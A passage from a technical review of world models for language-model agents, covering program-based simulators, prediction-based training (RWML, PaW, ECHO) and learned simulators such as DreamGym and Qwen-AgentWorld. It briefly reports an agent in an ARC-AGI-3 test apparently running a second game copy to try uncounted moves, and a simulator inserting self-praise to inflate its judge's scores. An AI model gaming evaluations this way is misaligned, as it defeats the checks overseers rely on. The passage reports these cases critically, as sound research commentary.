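WorldCoder learned from the same recorded runs here, so this comparison tests its programs but not its exploration. PatchWorld has the highest average, but its lead over ReAct comes entirely from a maze game, where it scored 100% and ReAct scored 83.3%. Without that game, ReAct averages 72.9% and PatchWorld 72.4%. All the maze scores are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six mazes. In ALFWorld, every program did worse than having no world model.

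The clearer benefit is that the PatchWorld program used no tokens for its predictions, while the prompted world model used about 64,000 per task. Bai and colleagues also found that better predictions can lead to worse decisions. When they added a table of memorised observations to the program, the word overlap between predicted and real text rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but the success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.9%.

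### Mind-Studio: programs for partially observable games

In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested world models written as programs on four Atari games in which the visible state doesn't determine what happens next. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the data from the game's memory doesn't include where platforms end or where the player can step onto a ladder. A language model writes the program in one pass from recorded transitions and a "skill file" that describes the game's objects, actions and layout, so some of the hidden information comes from outside the agent's experience, as in *From Word to World*.

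The system favours transitions in which something unusual happens, such as a collision, and keeps only what changed in each. This fits 279 examples into a prompt that would otherwise hold 17. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the program, the compact format raised single-step accuracy on new *Montezuma* data from 7.7% to 46.2%.

Dong and colleagues test the program during play by holding each possible action for 8 frames (16 in *Skiing*) in both the program and the real game. A prediction is correct if the player ends up at exactly the same pixel position in both. For the actions the planner chose in *Montezuma*, the program's accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs.

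That large gain in accuracy didn't help the agent get further. With Qwen3-Coder as planner, it reached five of eight subgoals whether the predictions came from Mind-Studio, PoE-World or a prompted language model. It also reached five when it could try actions in the real game first, so this planner couldn't benefit from better predictions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached all eight with the real game and five with each of the three learned sources, which suggests the programs were still not accurate enough for a better planner.

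The results in the other games are no clearer. In *Assault*, 95% of Mind-Studio's predictions for the chosen actions were right, and the Qwen3-Coder planner scored 84 points with Mind-Studio and 42 with PoE-World. But it scored only 21 with perfect predictions from the real game, so the score of a single run is a poor measure of prediction quality. Results were weak throughout in *Skiing*, where no run reached more than one gate.

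Dong and colleagues report that across 56 comparisons, the more accurate source did better in 16, worse in 12 and equally well in 28. Excluding ties, this is hardly better than chance. They attribute part of the gap between accuracy and success to the programs being deterministic, because an action that looks safe in the program can fail when an enemy moves or reappears at random.

### ARC-AGI-3: games that reward few actions

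ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions. The agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Scores range from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with first-time human players, so blind trial and error lowers the score.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a program for each game, check it against all past observations and plan with it. A separate tool runs the plan in the program and the real game together and stops at the first difference, so the agent doesn't carry out the rest of a plan based on a wrong program. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 41.29 with GPT-5.4 and 58.12 with GPT-5.5. In an early test setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves that wouldn't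 count. Rodionov closed this loophole and discarded the results.

A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested whether the program itself helped. In the simplest version, the agent only has to keep written notes on how the game works, but it can also write short scripts. The other versions add a permanent program, then prompts to simplify it, and finally tools that replay past actions in the program and flag every mismatch. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much the model reasons.

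| Version | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 34.16 | 40.67 | 58.85 | 72.51 |
| Program | 33.54 | 44.72 | 51.16 | 69.70 |
| Program, simplified | 30.60 | 53.10 | 58.35 | 73.09 |
| Program, simplified and checked | 39.16 | 53.72 | 65.64 | 74.78 |

Requiring a program without checks lowered the score in three of the four columns. The checked program scored highest in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the notes. Its lead is also uncertain, because each version played each game only once. With GPT-5.5, the checked program scored 85.93 on one game at the lower setting but only 4.76 at extra high. That drop lowered the extra-high average by about 3 points, more than the gap between the checked program and the notes.

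With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, the agent with notes and the agent with a checked program both completed all 183 levels. The human baseline for these levels is 17,135 actions. The agent with notes took 10,111. The agent with a checked program took 7,758, or 23% fewer, but its weighted token count was 3.4 times as high. At the next lower setting, the agent with notes left five levels unfinished, while the agent with a checked program completed all 183. Rodionov warns that the public games came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have been in its training data, and that neither agent has played the benchmark's private games.

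## RWML: training the agent itself to predict outcomes

Researchers can train the same language model that chooses an agent's actions to predict the results of those actions, instead of giving the agent a separate world model. In *From Word to World*, a short warm-up with this kind of training raised success in two text games, and the developers of Qwen-AgentWorld later tried a much larger one. Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML) makes prediction a full training stage with its own reward. It was developed in response to an earlier method that used supervised fine-tuning.

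### Early Experience

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert runs. At each step, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and a program executes each one and records what follows. In a flight-booking task, for example, the agent might propose entering an invalid date, and the program would record the website's error message, which an expert run would probably never include.

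Implicit world modelling (IWM), which served as a baseline for Imagine-then-Plan, trains the agent in two stages. The agent first learns to predict the observation that follows each action, including the expert's, and then learns to imitate the expert. Both stages together take as many training steps as plain imitation, so IWM has no advantage from longer training.

With Qwen2.5-7B, success on seen ALFWorld tasks rose from 78.1% with imitation alone to 82.8% with IWM, and success on unseen tasks rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. The percentages are consistent with 128 tasks per set, so the gains would be six and eight tasks. IWM beat imitation in all 24 combinations of eight benchmarks and three models, by 0.9 to 18.4 points.

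Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent with DPO to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives, without showing it what the alternatives led to. With Llama-3.1-8B, IWM scored higher than DPO on both ALFWorld (85.9% against 82.8%) and WebShop (58.6% against 53.1%). Seeing what an action led to was apparently more useful than knowing only that the expert had chosen differently.

Other groups found smaller or mixed effects. Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ALFWorld experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. IWM raised success from 84.9% to 85.6% on seen tasks and from 77.6% to 78.1% on unseen ones. On tau2-bench, it scored slightly lower than imitation (43.3% versus 43.7%). Their ALFWorld imitation agent was already better than the original IWM agent, which left less room for improvement. They describe mixing the prediction and imitation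 examples, whereas the original method trains on prediction first.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version without experts, in which the agent learned to predict the results of its own actions and then trained with GRPO. This version beat GRPO alone in three of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, its success rate was higher on ALFWorld (72.23% against 69.46%) but lower on WebShop (61.55% against 67.45%).

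### How RWML rewards a prediction

RWML uses neither expert runs nor task rewards. In ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B attempts each of 2,048 training tasks three times. These attempts give about 23,000 usable steps, each consisting of a history, an action and the observation that followed.

Yu and colleagues then remove most of the easy steps. To find them, they fine-tune a separate model on a tenth of the data and have it predict each remaining step ten times. About 30% of the steps are easy for this model, and only one in ten of those stays in the training set, which leaves 15,813 steps.

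The agent trains on these with GRPO. It reads the history and the action, reasons briefly and writes a predicted observation $\hat{o}_{t+1}$. An embedding model $E$ turns the prediction and the real observation into vectors, which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The reward in ALFWorld is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\!\big(E(\hat{o}_{t+1}), E(o_{t+1})\big) < 0.2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

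In one example, the task is to put a knife on a side table and the action is "go to countertop 1". The trained agent reasons that countertops usually hold kitchen items and predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop holds two butter knives, two forks, a mug, a spoon, a spatula, two wine bottles and a few other things.

Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.85. The distance is then 0.15, so the prediction gets a reward of 1. If two of the eight predictions in the group get 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful predictions receive an advantage of 1.73 and the other six receive −0.58. Supervised training would instead train the model to reproduce the exact text, including object numbers such as "fork 2", which the agent cannot predict.

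However, the reward can fail to penalize errors that matter. ALFWorld treats knives and butter knives as different objects, and the real countertop has no knife, so an agent looking for one would make a wasted trip if it relied on this prediction.

To check for such errors, Yu and colleagues had two people judge predictions without knowing which model had made them. They counted a prediction as correct only if it contained everything critical to the task. On ALFWorld, the share of correct predictions rose from 11% before training to 67% after. Measured by the reward, it rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. The reward is therefore somewhat lenient, but most of the improvement is real.

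In tau2-bench, the agent also has to predict what the customer will say, so the distance limit for those replies is a looser 0.4. Tool responses are structured data, and a missing field hardly changes their embedding, so their reward measures text overlap between the predicted and actual responses. The trained agent scored 38.8% with this setup and 34.7% with the embedding reward alone.

### Success with and without task rewards

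The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld agent is Qwen2.5-7B and the tau2-bench agent is Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised next-state prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then RL | 80.4 | 40.3 |
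| RWML, then RL | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation of expert runs | 82.5 | 43.7 |

The format-only agent trained on the same data for as long as the RWML agent, but was rewarded for any well-formed answer. It gained only about 2 points on ALFWorld, compared with almost 20 for RWML. Exposure to the environment's text and practice with the answer format therefore explain little of RWML's effect.

In ALFWorld, RWML alone did worse than RL trained on task success, which reached 81.0%. In tau2-bench, it did about as well as RL. Under the benchmark's official settings, where GPT-4.1 plays the customer and a run can last 100 steps, RWML alone scored 45.3% and RL alone 38.0%. Adding RL after RWML raised the score only to 46.0%.

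In ALFWorld, training with RWML before RL worked better than RL alone, especially in unfamiliar rooms. Success rose from 82.1% to 86.7% on seen tasks and from 79.2% to 90.1% on unseen ones.

### Invalid actions and repeated moves

Yu and colleagues also measured wasted actions. In ALFWorld, the share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59.30% to 39.45% after RWML. They counted commands such as "look" and "examine" as inefficient. In tau2-bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those with a made-up tool name, fell from 24.90% to 8.84%. The reward did not depend on whether an action was valid, so the agent apparently learned which actions are accepted by predicting the environment's responses.

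These figures compare RWML with an untrained agent. RL on task success also reduces wandering, so the figures don't show whether RWML removes any waste that RL would leave. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better data in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* Their group overlaps with the RWML team, and they retrained the ALFWorld agents with the same method.

They counted the different valid actions in each run (those that change the environment's state). The last column shows how many turns an agent spent on repeated or ineffective actions, which is the total number of turns minus this count. Runs stop after 30 turns.

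| Training | Turns per task | Different valid actions | Remaining turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| RWML | 24.9 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| RL | 12.6 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| RWML, then RL | 12.4 | 8.4 | 4.0 |

By this count, RWML alone removed almost no waste. RL alone removed most of it, and RWML followed by RL removed a little more. Some repeats, such as a second trip to the sink, are useful, so the actual waste is somewhat lower than the last column shows.

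Average run length was nearly the same whether or not the agent was trained with RWML before RL. If failed runs used all 30 turns, successful runs took about eight turns after RL alone and nine after RWML and RL. RWML made the agent try a wider range of actions and succeed more often, but it did not shorten successful runs. The additional tasks the agent solved may have been longer.

### Why supervised prediction collapsed

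Supervised next-state prediction, trained on the same recorded steps as RWML, reduced ALFWorld success from 13.0% to 2.8%. Yu and colleagues mainly blame the training target, which rewards exact wording over meaning. The recorded steps also contain observations but no reasoning, so the model learned to leave its reasoning empty when answering. They doubt that the missing reasoning explains the whole decline, because success also fell on tau2-bench with a different model.

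The agent also wasn't trained to choose actions after this stage. In Early Experience, imitation follows prediction and can restore the agent's ability to choose them. RL restored it here too, bringing the agent to 80.4%. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure, supervised prediction followed by RL reached only 60.8%, compared with 78.3% for RL alone.

RWML can collapse as well. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the untrained agent's actions were invalid, and when Yu and colleagues trained on all the steps, including the easy ones, success fell to 2.9%. They then replaced the agent's runs with scripted runs that had no invalid actions. Success on seen tasks was 22.0% with all steps kept and 26.5% with the easy ones removed, so the collapse came from the data. With the easy steps removed, the agent's own runs gave 34.4%, higher than the scripted runs. A moderate number of mistakes may therefore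 be useful, since they show the agent what the game rejects.

The choice of reward also affected success on ALFWorld. The success rate fell to 3.6% when a large language model, instead of the embedding model, scored the predictions from 0 to 1. It was 14.5% when the same language model gave a yes-or-no verdict. The language model sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment.

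### Forgetting and the starting model

Supervised prediction also damaged abilities unrelated to ALFWorld. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.3% before training, 67.2% after supervised prediction and 74.9% after RWML. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 32.8%, 25.3% and 28.8%. Qwen3-8B was trained for tau2-bench, and its scores fell much less. Its largest drop on any of the six tests was 2.4 points with supervised prediction and 1.1 with RWML.

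Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO, which trains a model on its own outputs and so tends to change it less. Supervised prediction substantially changed a larger share of the weights throughout the network.

RWML's benefit also depended on the starting model. On tau2-bench, Qwen2.5-7B benefited little, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved substantially. In a preliminary test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, RWML cut Qwen3-8B's tool-call errors from 41.8% to 31.6%, but success rose only from 3.1% to 5.6%. The model still lacked the programming knowledge these tasks require.

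### Did the RL baseline have as much training?

Every RL run in ALFWorld lasted 300 steps. The RWML stage added 6,144 attempts at training tasks and about 253,000 predictions (two passes over 15,813 steps, with eight predictions each). Yu and colleagues do not report an RL run extended to match this additional training.

Part of RWML's 6.9-point lead on ALFWorld could come from the additional training, since longer RL can produce gains of similar size. When Ge and colleagues doubled the number of GRPO steps, Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 67.45% to 71.22% on WebShop and from 58.15% to 70.70% on Sokoban.

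The agent that was trained on supervised prediction before RL had the same additional data and did no better than the agent trained with RL alone. But the supervised stage had harmed the agent, which makes it a poor control. Running RL after the format-only stage would have been a better control.

Xu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that RWML adds something RL does not learn by itself. They subtracted the starting model's weights from those of the RWML agent, which leaves the changes that RWML made, and did the same for the agent trained by RL. The change in a weight matrix can be written as

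$$\Delta = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the input patterns that the change responds to, the columns of $U$ are the output directions it affects, and $\Sigma$ gives the strength of each pair.

They then took the agent trained with RWML and RL and removed RWML's 500 main output directions from the changes RL had made. The agent succeeded on 91.7% of seen tasks and 84.9% of unseen ones, up from 87.0% and 81.8%. Keeping only those directions in RL's changes reduced success to 60.4% and 56.8%, while keeping only RWML's 500 main input patterns gave 83.6% and 79.7%. RL's changes therefore seem to respond to much the same inputs as RWML's but affect the output differently.

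Merging the RWML agent's weights with those of a separately trained RL-only agent raised average success from 78.3% to 83.2%, without any further training. Training with RWML first and then RL gave 84.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on RWML giving RL a better starting point. The gain still depends on the additional RWML training, so it remains unclear whether RWML would beat RL alone with an equal training budget.

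### PaW: prediction during RL

An agent can also learn to predict from the same attempts that it uses for RL, so agents trained with and without prediction can be compared after the same number of real interactions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called PaW. During each RL update, PaW also trains the agent to predict the observations that followed its actions, which takes about 2% more time and memory.

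The table shows success rates in percent with Qwen2.5. GiGPO, the GRPO variant by Feng and colleagues, also compares actions taken in the same situation.

| Model and RL method | ALFWorld, RL alone | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, RL alone | WebShop, with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 70.0 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6 | 90.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
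| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 91.8 | 73.8 | 76.7 |

PaW improved results in every row, though the gain on ALFWorld was only 1 point with the strongest baseline. As with RWML, the gain was larger in unfamiliar rooms. After training only in the seen rooms, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 66.7% of unseen tasks with GRPO and 76.3% with PaW.

To test whether the agent learns what its actions do, Lu and colleagues shuffled the observations so they no longer matched the actions. ALFWorld success fell from 77.9% to 72.2%, close to GRPO's 70.0%. With random tokens as targets, it was 69.8%.

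Predicting outcomes helped most when RL had almost no rewards to learn from. With GRPO alone, Llama-3.2-3B rarely earned a reward during training and succeeded on 4.0% of WebShop tasks. With PaW, it also learned to predict the results of its failed attempts, which was enough to get it to its first successes, and its success rate reached 62.2%.

PaW trains next-token prediction with the loss $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token, instead of the usual $-\log p$. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$, so it is largest for the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, such as a random product code. The gradient of PaW's loss has size $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also skips tokens whose probability already exceeds 0.2, and it predicts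 only the results of the 75% of actions about which the agent was least certain.

The prediction loss has a weight of 1 on tasks where every attempt in a group fails, and the weight falls towards 0 as the average reward approaches its maximum. When Lu and colleagues put the usual loss back, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO alone.

### ECHO: predicting terminal output

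Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, nevertheless got good results with the usual loss. Their agents work in a terminal, where each command returns output such as a list of files or an error message. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the terminal's output.

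The small weight may explain why this worked. At $\lambda = 0.1$, performance stalled or fell. At 0.2, some agents ended up running commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. PaW's weight can reach 1, so its poor results with the usual loss may come partly from weighting prediction too heavily. The two methods scale their losses differently, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

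The next table compares GRPO and ECHO on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Success and timeouts are percentages of attempts, and turns are averages per attempt.

| Starting model | Success, GRPO | Success, ECHO | Timeouts, GRPO | Timeouts, ECHO | Turns, GRPO | Turns, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70 | 5.17 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert runs | 7.64 | 7.87 | 45.2 | 24.7 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
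| Qwen3-14B | 5.17 | 10.79 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 22.0 | 23.5 |

Each agent attempted each of 89 tasks five times. Successful attempts rose from 12 to 23 for Qwen3-8B, from 23 to 48 for Qwen3-14B, and from 34 to 35 for the agent fine-tuned on expert runs.

With ECHO, the fine-tuned agent used 43% fewer turns but solved hardly any more tasks, while Qwen3-14B gained the most successes and used slightly more turns. On easier tasks held out from the training set, ECHO raised success for all three models, for example from 54.9% to 63.7% with Qwen3-8B.

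ECHO can also reduce the number of real interactions needed for training. Qwen3-8B reached its best total score on three development tests after 240 training steps with ECHO and 460 with GRPO. The fine-tuned model needed 260 steps with ECHO and 400 with GRPO. Qwen3-14B needed 380 with either method but reached a higher score with ECHO.

Unlike GRPO, ECHO made the agents much better at predicting the results of another model's commands. For Qwen3-8B, the average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on different tasks.

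Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the task reward and trained their best 8-billion-parameter agent for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. Success rose by 10.0 points from about 11% on a set of Python tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite, a set of more varied terminal tasks. They suggest that Python's error messages show directly what needs fixing, whereas the output in TBLite often gives little indication of which command would help. For both sets, they trained only on runs without malformed commands and report the best result during training, which makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

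### WMAct: a reward for fewer redundant actions

In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) target wasted actions directly. Their method, WMAct, has no prediction loss. The agent learns by RL in three grid puzzles (Sokoban, a maze and a taxi game), and its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions and $N_{\text{eff}}$ the number that changed the state. An agent that solves a puzzle in 20 actions but walks into a wall five times gets 75% of the full reward.

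This formula penalises actions that have no effect, but not all pointless ones. If the same agent also walked back and forth for 20 moves, 35 of its 40 actions would count as effective and its reward would rise to 87.5%.

WMAct also limits the number of turns, which makes such padding harder. Every 100 training rounds, it resets the limit to halfway between the average and the highest number of turns in recent runs. If the average is 6 and the highest is 20, the limit becomes 13. The agent can explore freely at first but later has to plan more before it acts.

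In the tests, the agent has to write its whole plan in one turn, without any feedback. The table shows how often it solved Sokoban puzzles of the same difficulty as in training.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| RL on whole plans, no interaction | 49.12% |
| RL with interaction | 64.21% |
| With the scaled reward | 73.68% |
| With the scaled reward and falling turn limit | 78.57% |

Interaction during training evidently taught the agent some of the puzzle's dynamics, which it could use without feedback. The scaled reward added 9 points and the falling limit another 5. When Shu and colleagues replaced the falling limit with a fixed penalty for each step, success was 72.43%. In larger mazes, success rose from 36.52% with ordinary interactive RL to 50.59% with the full method, and in the taxi game it rose from 39.16% to 62.16%.

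These results come from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with additional training in reasoning. When Shu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, practice with feedback did not improve its ability to plan without feedback. They attribute this to the weaker model's lack of reasoning habits such as checking and correcting its own plans.

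## Qwen-AgentWorld: training agents inside a learned simulator

An agent trained inside a world model can learn by trial and error without affecting the real environment, even if it deletes the wrong file or refunds the wrong customer thousands of times. The agents in *From Word to World* imitated successful runs that had been collected in a simulator. In RL, the simulator has to respond during training to each action the agent tries, including actions that never appeared in the simulator's own training data, and the agent's reward depends on those responses.

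### DreamGym

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, introduced DreamGym, which trains agents this way on shopping, household and web tasks. The simulator is a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. For each recorded step, a stronger language model wrote an explanation of why the action had its result, and the simulator learned to write such an explanation before its prediction:

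$$(z_t, \hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) \sim M(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, d_1, \ldots, d_k).$$

Here $z_t$ is the explanation, and $\hat{r}_{t+1}$ is the predicted completion signal. The examples $d_1, \ldots, d_k$ are similar past steps from a replay buffer, which starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises. The simulator reproduces only a list of a web page's elements, not the page's code.

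The same model also invents new practice tasks. It writes variations of the tasks on which the rewards $r_i$ of the agent's $n$ attempts vary most:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2.$$

With eight attempts, $V$ is 0.25 if four succeed, about 0.11 if one succeeds, and 0 if all succeed or all fail. Practice therefore concentrates on tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

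The table shows success rates in percent after GRPO. The real-environment runs used 80,000 real transitions (single steps), and the runs in the last column used 5,000 after simulated practice.

| Environment and agent | Real environment | Simulator only | Simulator, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
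| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Simulated practice alone nearly matched real RL in WebShop, but it scored lower with all three agents in ALFWorld, by up to 9 points. Mixing in 5,000 real transitions usually produced better results than real RL. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, an older RL method. Across both methods, mixed training beat real RL in 9 of 12 comparisons in WebShop and ALFWorld.

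"Simulator only" training still depends on real data, because the simulator learned from 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 transitions per environment, so comparing 80,000 real transitions with zero greatly overstates the reduction in real data for a single agent. The reduction grows when several agents share a simulator. Six real RL runs in WebShop would take 480,000 transitions, whereas one simulator and six short real runs would take about 66,000. Some of the recordings already existed, including 1,600 human demonstrations in WebShop.

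The WebArena-Lite results warrant more caution. Chen and colleagues write that success on this benchmark exceeded 30%, but their results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in the simulator. The test has 165 tasks, so the largest gain over GRPO training in the real environment is 11 tasks. That real-environment baseline was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four sessions at a time and the benchmark sometimes misjudged whether an attempt had succeeded.

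Much of DreamGym's advantage there seems to come from its choice of tasks. Without the task generator, its success rate fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, the same as with real RL. In WebShop it fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Real environments could use a similar curriculum, but someone would have to check that each new task was possible.

### Three stages of training

DreamGym needs a separately trained simulator for each environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained one family of simulators for seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers and tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. The simulators describe screens in text. The smaller one has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and the larger has 397 billion, with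 17 billion active. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed them, has released the smaller model's weights.

The training data include more than 10 million trajectories. In the first stage, continued pretraining, the models learned from these trajectories to predict environment responses. They also trained on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital system, for example, requires some medical knowledge. Many recorded responses merely repeat the request, so a program compared the words in each action with those in the response. It kept only 5% of the tokens in the clearest repetitions as training targets, but left the full text in the history for later predictions.

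Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three candidate answers for each of 10,250 recorded steps, and a judge selected the best one or rejected all three. This left 7,094 examples.

The last stage was RL on a pool of 92,308 examples. A language model judged each predicted response against a rubric, and for some examples a program also checked specific facts. Zuo and colleagues weighted the two signals 9 to 1. During training, the simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding self-praise to its output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this with the programmed checks and stricter instructions to the judge.

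### AgentWorldBench

AgentWorldBench, introduced in the same paper, tests a simulator on 2,170 steps recorded from five agents on nine existing benchmarks. The simulator receives the real history and the next action, then predicts the environment's response. GPT-5.2 compares this prediction with the real response and gives it 1 to 5 points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and overall quality, which covers completeness and concision. The benchmark converts the average to a score from 0 to 100.

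The judge treats predictable and unpredictable content differently. If an agent writes "hello" to a file and later prints the file, the simulated output must contain "hello". If it lists the running processes, their IDs only have to look plausible. Plausible content is also enough for files that existed before the run and whose contents the simulator has never seen. Exact match would penalise these harmless differences.

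| Model | MCP tools | Search | Terminal | Software | Screens, average of three | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.9 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 64.8 | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 57.8 |
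| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 |

Training clearly improved both Qwen models, the smaller one more. The larger model leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, and it had an advantage because its RL reward used the same five criteria as the benchmark. In a separate test with programmed checks, training raised the larger model's score from 60.0% to 67.1%, so it had learned more than how to score well with a judge. But GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% on that test, and two Claude models also scored higher than Qwen-AgentWorld.

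Search was the hardest domain for every model, probably because the answer depends on documents that the simulator cannot access. Improvement carried over between domains. RL on terminal data alone raised the search score from 20.2 to 32.0 and the software score from 52.0 to 63.5. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the judge scores highly.

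GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general-purpose model, has since beaten these scores in some domains with the help of recorded examples. When Long and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark with a plain prompt, it scored 55.8 on terminals and 65.9 on software. Their Trace2Env system, which looks up evidence from past runs, raised these scores to 65.4 and 70.6 without training the model.

### Practice in 4,000 simulated environments

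Zuo and colleagues then used the larger Qwen-AgentWorld to train agents for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles tasks such as email, files and scheduling. None of the simulator's training data came from OpenClaw. They generated about 4,000 variants of the starting states and requests from a small set of real runs, then trained a Qwen3.5-35B agent on these variants with RL. Each attempt lasted up to 50 turns, and the reward was based on a written description of the required result.

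| Simulator used for practice | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The two simulators were alternatives in the same experiment, so the choice of tasks probably does not explain the difference between them. The comparison is therefore the paper's best evidence that a more faithful simulator trains a better agent. A cleaner test would have compared Qwen-AgentWorld-397B with Qwen3.5-397B, the model it was trained from. Zuo and colleagues also didn't train an agent in real OpenClaw environments for comparison.

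### Deliberately difficult responses

A simulator can follow instructions about how to behave, which a real service can't. For MCP tasks, Zuo and colleagues used this ability, which they call controllable simulation, to have the simulator return occasional errors, spread results over several pages, or leave out information so that the agent had to make another call. The table gives the agent's success rates in percent on two benchmarks that use real tools. The agent is an internal 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 checkpoint.

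| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary simulated RL | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated RL with difficult responses | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Ordinary practice in the simulator achieved very little. The difficult responses led to about 12 more successes than ordinary practice on MCPMark's 127 tasks. The Tool Decathlon percentages are consistent with 35, 34 and 39 successes out of 108, so the gain there could easily be due to chance.

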